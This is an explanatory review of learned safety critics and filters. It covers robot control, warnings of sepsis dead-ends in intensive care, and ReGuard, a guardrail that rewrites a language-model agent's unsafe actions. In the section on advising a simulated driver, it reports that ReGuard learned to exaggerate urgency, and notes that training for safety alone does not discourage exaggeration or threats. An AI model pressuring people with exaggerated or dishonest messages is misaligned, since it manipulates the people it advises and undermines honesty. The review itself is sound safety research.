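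The researchers added the histogram to several safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and CRPO. CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. Each cell in the table below gives the harm done during training, then task performance, averaged over five training runs.

| Task (harm / performance) | CPO | CPO with histogram | CRPO | CRPO with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen (drops / return) | 6,667 / 4,154 | 4,797 / 7,176 | 5,752 / 7,893 | 4,626 / 8,800 |
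| Driving in traffic (total cost / success rate) | 2,715 / 9% | 1,997 / 47% | 2,966 / 22% | 2,889 / 53% |
| Point robot to goal (cost per 100 steps / return) | 1.61 / 6.25 | 1.49 / 11.63 | 1.58 / 7.49 | 1.51 / 10.49 |
| Point robot pressing buttons (cost per 100 steps / return) | 1.64 / 0.91 | 1.53 / 2.21 | 1.58 / 1.47 | 1.53 / 3.12 |

The histogram raised performance and reduced harm in every row, but the gain in performance was usually larger. With CPO, the hand dropped the pen 28% less often, while the robot heading for a goal nearly doubled its return and lowered its cost by only 7%. The driving results varied widely between runs.

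Mani and colleagues also tried giving CPO a single number, the current policy's failure probability. This didn't help, which they attribute to CPO already having a critic for cost. A histogram trained only on the current policy's runs helped, but less than one trained on runs from several policies.

The histogram also helped on a new task. The researchers trained it while the point robot pressed buttons, then reused it unchanged for an agent learning to reach goals. That agent learned faster than plain CPO. A histogram trained from scratch on the new task gave better final performance, and one trained on the old task and then on the new one matched that performance and met the cost limit sooner.

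#### Danger as the agent has experienced it

The histogram describes what happened after the agent visited similar states, so it depends on how the agent behaved there. If half the records for the robot in state C on the ledge come from careful steps and half from hurried ones, the estimated risk is 0.35, although the lowest achievable risk is 0.2.

An agent that sees a risk of 0.35 in the histogram can't tell whether better behaviour would reduce it. This matters less here than in a filter, because no action is banned for exceeding a fixed risk threshold. The policy can still try a careful step and learn from the result.

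The paper describes the training data as the agent's entire experience, but its appendix explains that a fixed-size buffer discards the oldest runs so that the histogram doesn't keep describing policies unlike the current one. The same histogram can therefore mean different things at different points in training. With algorithms that update the policy at every step, training was unstable until the researchers updated the histogram network much less often.

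The histogram covers only H steps, so it misses more distant danger, as other short-horizon estimates do. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track to an unsafe state. At the entrance, the histogram shows little risk, although achievable safety is already zero.

### Intrinsic fear: an early danger model

Nearly a decade earlier, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained a similar predictor for a different purpose. They noticed that agents trained by deep Q-learning kept repeating fatal mistakes. Once an agent avoided a danger, examples of it disappeared from the training data, further training overwrote what the network had learned from them, and the policy gradually returned to the dangerous behavior.

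Their fear model F(s) predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. It learns from two permanent stores, one with the last k states before each catastrophe and one with all other states. The prediction then lowers the Q-learning target:

target = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so F overestimates the probability of rare catastrophes. If 1% of all stored states are dangerous, a state that precedes a catastrophe on 1% of visits gets a score of about 0.5. The score can still discourage the agent from entering dangerous states, but a person shouldn't read it as a probability.

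Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. If ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.01 with λ = 0.5, which they used for Atari games. With λ = 40, which they used for a simple hill-climbing game, the limit is 0.8, a very weak guarantee when rewards can't exceed 1.

On the hill, where reward rises towards a fatal edge, agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. They also earned more reward in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but died about as often as before in Seaquest.

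The choice of k mattered most in a pole-balancing task. With k = 5, some agents kept failing because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. The researchers then used k = 20.

### Warnings in intensive care

Researchers can't let an algorithm experiment on patients, but it can learn from the many deaths in hospital records. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* uses such records to look for states in which no treatment could prevent death. The data cover 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. Each four-hour period of a patient's record includes 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment pairs one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise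 blood pressure.

The method learns two value functions without discounting:

- Q_D assigns −1 to death and 0 to everything else. For the best later treatment, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. The paper calls 1 + Q_D(s, a) the "maximum hope of a positive outcome". This is the achievable safety S\*(s, a).
- Q_R assigns +1 to recovery and 0 to everything else, so it gives the highest achievable probability of recovery.

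If every stay ends in either death or recovery, exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and the second function adds no information. Trained networks make errors, however, so the method raises a flag only when both estimates are low enough. A red flag requires Q_D to be at most −0.25 and Q_R to be at most 0.75. For a yellow flag, the thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85.

Taken literally, a red flag could mean a 75% chance of recovery, so it doesn't establish that death is certain. The researchers chose the thresholds by comparing patients who died with patients who survived, and they expect the networks to overestimate the chance of survival.

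The method rates a patient's state by the median estimate over the 25 treatments instead of the highest. This prevents a single overestimate from setting the rating, but the rating no longer measures what the best treatment could achieve. If one treatment could save the patient and the other 24 could not, the method would still flag the state.

The table shows the share of test patients with each flag. Yellow excludes patients who already had a red flag.

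| Hours before the end of the record | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rarely false, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag even four hours before the end. The method also gave red flags to individual treatments. A day before the end, it flagged 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died and 0.6% of those given to survivors.

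A first flag, red or yellow, was much weaker evidence. Of the 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before that flag and 16 hours after it, 77 survived. The estimates had begun to fall four to eight hours before the flag, when doctors also sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, so the doctors may often have noticed the decline before the flag appeared.

#### What hospital records can't show

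Doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, so a network can wrongly attribute deaths caused by the illness to a drug. If the doctors' reasons are missing from the 44 measurements, more records of the same kind won't correct this error.

Another problem is that "death" refers to the last recorded point, which can be when staff disconnect life support or when a patient asks to end treatment. If doctors withdraw care from patients who look beyond help, the records will show that such patients die, whether or not more treatment could have saved them.

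Survival is also a noisy measure of treatment quality. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very ill patient may die despite the best care. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, policies trained only on survival had the lowest returns. The four-hour steps also oversimplify treatment, because a patient can deteriorate and receive several treatments within one step. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates patients in continuous time, so the interval between treatments affects the outcome.

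The 2021 researchers had not tested their flags at another hospital or asked clinicians to review them. They warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment.

#### Earlier flags from worst-case estimates

The follow-up paper *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) predicts the whole distribution of outcomes and averages only the worst fraction α of them. It also adds the pessimistic training term from conservative Q-learning. On newer records of 6,188 sepsis patients, divided into hourly steps, the new method raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average than the original.

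The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The new method reached 0.79 and the original 0.66, and the paper bases its claim of 20% better detection on this difference.

With exact estimates, however, averaging the worst outcomes would only make the threshold stricter. The outcome is −1 for death and 0 for survival. If the probability of death is p and α is 0.1, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is −10p until p reaches 0.1, and −1 from there on. This can't improve how the score ranks patients, so the higher AUC must come from better training. The paper's comparison supports this, since the pessimistic term and predicting the distribution each raised the AUC to 0.77 on their own.

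Killian and colleagues found that the new flags came earlier for survivors too, by a similar amount, so some of the extra warning time probably comes from a more sensitive alarm. Clinicians can adjust this sensitivity through α and the thresholds.

### How many mistakes can the agent afford?

A person who oversees several machines needs to know where a mistake would matter most. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by the return an agent would lose if it acted at random for n steps:

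criticality = E[return under π] − E[return if the next n actions are random and π follows]

Their "safety margin" is the largest number of random actions that keeps this loss within a chosen tolerance. It counts actions, unlike the margin l(s), which measures distance from failure. The cart moving at 4 metres per second, 7 metres from the wall, has a safety margin of 0 if the tolerance is small, because two of its three actions lead to a crash.

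Measuring the loss directly requires many simulations from the same moment, which is too slow during operation. The researchers therefore use a signal that is quick to compute: the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values, or between the log probabilities of its most and least likely actions. From 1,000 simulated games per agent, they estimated the usual loss at each level of the signal. They set the margin so that the loss should stay within the tolerance about 95% of the time. In games reserved for testing, the underlying limits held in at least 93% of cases.

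They tested the margins on two agents that played the Atari shooting game Beamrider, one trained with the A3C algorithm and the other with APE-X. The table gives the average margin, measured in actions, for a tolerance of 1 unit of reward.

| Agent | Whole game | 4 steps before death | 1 step before death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

For APE-X, the margin gave almost no warning four steps ahead. In 47% of A3C's deaths and 22% of APE-X's, the signal one step before death was among its highest 5% of values. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. They didn't test this with human supervisors, who would have little time to react one step before a death, when it might already be unavoidable.

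Criticality can also be low because the agent is already acting badly. If the robot in C always hurries, a random choice between the two steps would raise its chance of surviving from 0.5 to 0.65. With a reward of 1 for surviving, the criticality is −0.15, so mistakes look tolerable judging by the margin, although the robot fails half the time. In an irrecoverable state, random actions can't reduce safety any further, so the margin can be unlimited.

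Grushin and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They found that the quick signal usually stayed high before a death, probably because the agent had learned from similar situations in which its choice did matter. They considered measuring the loss against the best possible policy instead, but rejected this as impractical because it requires finding that policy first.

### What an alarm needs

An alarm has to leave enough time for a response. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to react and make the cart brake. At 4 metres per second, the cart covers 8 metres in that time and another 6 while braking, so the alarm must sound at least 14 metres from the wall. Achievable safety is still 1 at 7 metres, so an alarm triggered by a drop in achievable safety will sound only when the cart can no longer stop. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the available warning time their humanoid's critic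 used, but a person also needs a minimum number of seconds to respond.

False alarms accumulate with the number of checks. If each check of a safe patient has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent, about 3.5% of safe patients will have at least one false alarm in 72 hours of four-hourly checks. With hourly checks, 13% will. At the same error rate, a robot that checks ten times a second would have a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the number of separate alarms. A designer can also require the danger to persist before raising an alarm. In the Boston records, only 0.5% of survivors stayed red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with about a third of the patients who died.

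When failures are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose one run in 100 ends in failure, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those runs and in 5% of safe ones. About 85% of the alarms will be false. An operator who learns this may start to ignore them.

Tests also have to use only the information a person would have at the time. Counting flags by hours before death is useful for research, but a doctor on the ward doesn't know when, or whether, a patient will die. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) gives a language-model agent only the data available up to the current simulated time, then checks whether the agent's alerts anticipate treatments and organ failures that appear later in the record.

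The operator also needs to know whether the number assumes the agent's actual behavior or the best possible behavior. If the robot in A is about to take the ledge and hurry through C, a screen that shows only its achievable safety of 1 would reassure the operator just before a likely fall. A patient's "maximum hope" can mislead in the same way, because it assumes the best treatment at every later step.

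Showing both policy safety and achievable safety would separate the danger the agent adds from the danger it can't avoid. If achievable safety is high and policy safety is low, the operator can help by taking over or switching to a backup policy. If both are low, the operator may only be able to limit the damage, for example by clearing people from the aisle. The policy safety estimate must describe the controller currently acting. If an engineer updates the task policy but keeps the old critic, the operator could see a reassuring score for a policy that no longer controls the robot.

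## Safety critics for camera images and for language-model agents

The warehouse cart's state consists of two numbers, its speed and its distance to the wall. A robot that relies on a camera receives images instead, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, none of which is a speed or a distance. A language-model agent receives a page of text. People can usually recognise a failure in an image or a text, but they can't write a formula for how close a state is to failure, or equations for what happens next. The critic has to use a representation that another network has learned, so that network's errors affect the critic's estimates.

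### A critic trained inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They used a world model, which has two parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that ideally keeps what matters. A second network predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. The method has four steps:

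1. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, and trained the world model to predict what came next in them.
2. They marked by hand the images that showed a spill. A classifier learned to give safe latent states a score of at least δ and failures a score of at most −δ. This score serves as the safety margin.
3. They trained a critic and a backup policy with the discounted equation for margins. The world model supplied the next states, so this step caused no further spills. Each imagined run started from a real recorded image. In a simpler car simulation it lasted only 25 steps, which kept the predictions from drifting too far from the data.
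4. On the robot, 15 times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If the critic's value there is 0.3 or less, the backup policy takes over.

The classifier's training loss is zero once safe images score above δ and failures below −δ, so the score doesn't measure how close the sweets are to falling. It can stay at δ until they fall and then drop straight to −δ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the critic would then rate a state as safe even when a spill was certain, unless the spill was less than 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds, away.

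*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses such a critic to make corrections smoother. It describes the critic's value under the backup policy as the "safest" the robot could be in a given latent state, but this is only the safety achievable within the world model. When Nakamura and colleagues excluded right turns from the simulated car's training data, the critic rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

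With full data, the image-based critic was nearly as accurate on the car task as one that received the exact position. In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one run, the critic detected a failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares results over 50 runs and includes a SQRL-style critic, which estimates the probability of failure.

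| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL-style, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real robot, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy, using demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those spills lost only one sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar while the world model still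 predicted the movements of a Skittles bag.

### When the predictions are wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles. The car never entered one of them in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that obstacle, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions wrongly rates driving into the obstacle as a way to reach safety.

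Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If u is the disagreement, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant, the new margin is

min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

so the critic treats a prediction with too much disagreement as a failure. The researchers choose ε from held-out recordings so that few familiar movements exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar dangers will cause disagreement.

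One test of UNISafe used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe interfered more, overriding 38% of actions compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and it left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. In another test, a real robot replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

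Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures prediction error at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then sets a radius based on recent errors and uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state.

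They tested this on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, with 480 replayed runs across four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the three earlier ones. In a simulation with similar timing faults, however, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the arm.

Cao and Bansal also prove an upper limit on how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used on the robot and a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62% of the steps and holds with at least 75% probability, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. The method also increases the radius only after the model has made a wrong prediction.

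### When the danger is out of view

Some dangers don't appear in the camera image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained with both an ordinary and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

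The researchers then trained a third world model that received ordinary images but had to predict the thermal ones too. Although the robot had no thermal camera, the model's filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It acted earlier and at more varied temperatures, because it still could not measure the heat. The model apparently learned from the extra training data that lifting the pan helps, but not when it becomes necessary.

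In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Suppose half the bottles are full and tilting always spills a full one. Full and empty bottles look identical in the images, so the best possible estimate of the tilt's safety is 0.5, which is too high for a full bottle and too low for an empty one. Kim and colleagues found that the camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor in the robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

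They corrected for this by lowering the risk threshold at which each filter intervenes until it would miss about 12% of spills. This threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only filter and 0.24 for the filter with touch. Both filters then let the robot spill from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18% because its lower threshold makes up for the missing information by blocking harmless actions.

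An encoder can also discard information about a danger that the camera shows. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, placed a block in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The planner's world model encoded the two scenes in each pair as almost the same latent state, and a safety filter based on the model made the same decision in both.

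They then compared filters on three representations, each set to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions:

| Source of the latent state | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

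The planner alone also reached 72% of goals, but far more of its runs ended in a collision. The first row shows that an average guarantee can hide failures on one type of obstacle. That filter met its 2% target because it caught most collisions with walls, but its miss rate for blocks was more than seven times the target. These results come from one maze and one planner.

### A critic in front of a finished policy

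In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) assume that a robot already has a task policy that must not be retrained. Their critic has two outputs. One estimates the risk of a collision, and the other estimates a softer cost that rises when the robot is close to an obstacle, is heading towards it or will soon be too close.

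If both estimates are low, the robot carries out the policy's action. At moderate risk, the filter samples alternative actions and follows the critic's gradient to find a correction, which it uses only if the correction lowers the risk and stays close to the original action. At high risk of a collision, a recovery policy takes over. The critic learns first from recorded runs and then while the filter is operating. The table shows how many simulated runs included a collision.

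| Task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% |
| Robot arm moving an object past a wall | 94% | 13% |

On the last task, the share of runs that achieved the goal also rose, from 90.0% to 95.3%. In one run, the unprotected arm got stuck against the wall, while the corrections lifted the protected arm over it. The approach was still limited in the mazes, where the robot hit something in roughly a third of its runs.

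### From Refusal to Recovery: replacing a language model's unsafe action

Developers often protect a language model with a guardrail, a program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Blocking is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions, but if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer causes the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead replace the unsafe action with a safer one in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

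They describe the agent's work as a sequence of decisions, with these parts:

- The world state is what is really the case, such as the car's position or the contents of a shopping basket. The agent has no direct access to it.
- The observation is a text that describes the situation, such as the distances to nearby obstacles or the elements of a web page.
- The agent's action is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.
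- The physical action follows from the text. Software may turn "steer left" into a steering command, or a person may read the advice and act on it.
- The safety margin measures the outcome instead of the wording. For the car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for the basket it is the budget minus the total price.

The language model's encoding of the recent text serves as the latent state. The critic learns the safety value from the results of actions in a simulator, using the same discounted equation as for robots.

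One of the paper's examples shows why an action's outcome matters more than its wording. An agent with a $50 budget had seven items in its basket, worth $469.89, and could remove five before it had to pay. An unprotected model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the second removal, it could still have finished with a basket worth $31.46. After the third, the cheapest basket it could reach cost $50.99, so a harmless-looking request to delete a $14.47 item had put the agent in an irrecoverable state. The agent eventually paid $118.98.

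Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail, ReGuard, by adapting Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. It assigns a safety value to each possible next token. When it writes a replacement, it chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

exp[ (b + β · Q) / T ]

where b is the original model's score for the token, Q is its safety value, β sets the weight on safety, and T controls randomness. The original score helps to keep the text fluent.

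#### Driving and shopping

In the first test, a car had to pass obstacles, and each recovery policy steered throughout using text descriptions:

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on near-perfect verdicts on each action | 81.9% | 16.2% |
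| Trained with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |

Training on single actions works well if the verdicts already account for later consequences, but the language model used as the judge could not provide such verdicts. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were not trained for this task, and newer models may do better.

ReGuard's ratings of which situations were safe agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that knew the exact position. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt then failed. The critic therefore estimated achievable safety well but overestimated the policy safety of ReGuard, which has to carry out the recovery.

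The researchers also used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove, without retraining it for each. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a standard guardrail, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. All three models had their highest success rate with ReGuard. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, an option that doesn't exist in a moving car. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard helped little, since its warnings often came when a crash was already unavoidable.

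In the shopping test, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 baskets within budget, compared with 4 or 5 for the unprotected Llama models. GPT-4o also kept 7 within budget without special training, so a general model may already be able to recover in familiar tasks. Eight baskets are too few to rank ReGuard against GPT-4o.

### Achievable safety when people are part of the system

In the third test, the agent could only give advice. Another language model played the driver, who read the advice and chose how to steer. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard the correct direction, so the test measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

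| Simulated driver | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

Achievable safety here is the highest probability of avoiding failure that any sequence of messages could produce with a particular driver. The results give lower bounds on this probability, averaged over the test runs, of about 0.75 for the first driver and 0.43 for the second. They don't show how much of the remaining danger comes from the drivers' stubbornness and how much from poor advice.

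People also change in response to what they hear. Suppose a driver follows the first urgent warning with probability 0.9 and later ones with probability 0.6. An agent that uses its first warning on a harmless bend lowers the achievable safety at the next real danger, even though the road is the same. The state must therefore include the number of past warnings or the driver's trust. A critic trained with a driver whose trust never changes will overestimate the value of frequent warnings.

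How safe the agent can be also depends on which messages it is allowed to send. With the driver who needed urgency, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write "RIGHT" in capitals. Training a policy only for safety does not discourage exaggeration or threats if they work better. Restricting it to honest messages may lower the achievable safety, but that lower value is the relevant one for a designer who would never permit dishonest messages.

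The number of possible messages also creates a statistical problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 strings of ten tokens. The critic takes a maximum over the vocabulary at each token, so it is prone to overestimation bias. Errors in the simulated person add to this bias, because training rewards any phrase that works on the simulation, even if it would not work on a human driver.

### Reusing a critic on new tasks

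ReGuard protected several agents on the same task, but agents in use also receive new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than the ability to do them. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that ignored safety or one that respected it. The table shows how far the agents' outputs were from the teacher's, so lower is better. The scales differ between the two settings.

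| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated drone | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model handling customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

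The proposed explanation is that a small change in the task can require a large change in safe behaviour. If a drone's target moves slightly, the direct route hardly changes, but the safe route may switch to the other side of a forbidden region.

They prove a version of this for linear systems by comparing how strongly the best controller responds to a change in the task with and without protection against disturbances. In the simplest case, with one state variable and both the control's strength and the penalty for using it set to 1, the protected controller is at least 1/(6a) times as sensitive as the unprotected one, where a is the share of the present state that carries over to the next step. For a = 0.01, this bound is about 17. For a = 0.2, it is 0.83, which is below 1, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. The theorem doesn't apply when a is above about 0.26. In their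 numerical tests, the protected controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem didn't guarantee this.

The study covers only imitation and did not test critics, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. The drone's forbidden regions stayed in place when its target moved, so the safety it could achieve from each state did not change, although the safest route to the target did. This favours learning a critic for achievable safety once and using it to filter each new task policy, much as SQRL reused its critic. A critic that rates the current policy lacks this advantage because the policy changes with each task.

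A safety critic is harder to reuse when the new task changes the dynamics or the definition of failure. For example, a new website may respond differently to the same click, and a critic trained to predict overspending has not learned to predict whether an agent will leak a customer's address. Even if neither changes, the new task can lead the agent into states that are missing from the critic's training data.

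*AnySafe* (2025) partly solves the problem of changing definitions of failure. Its user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, which the critic takes as an extra input. The critic must then learn how the safety value changes from one constraint to another, which may be as hard to generalise as the safe behaviour in Slutzky and colleagues' experiments. An engineer would need labelled failures of the new kind to test such a critic before relying on it for a new constraint.
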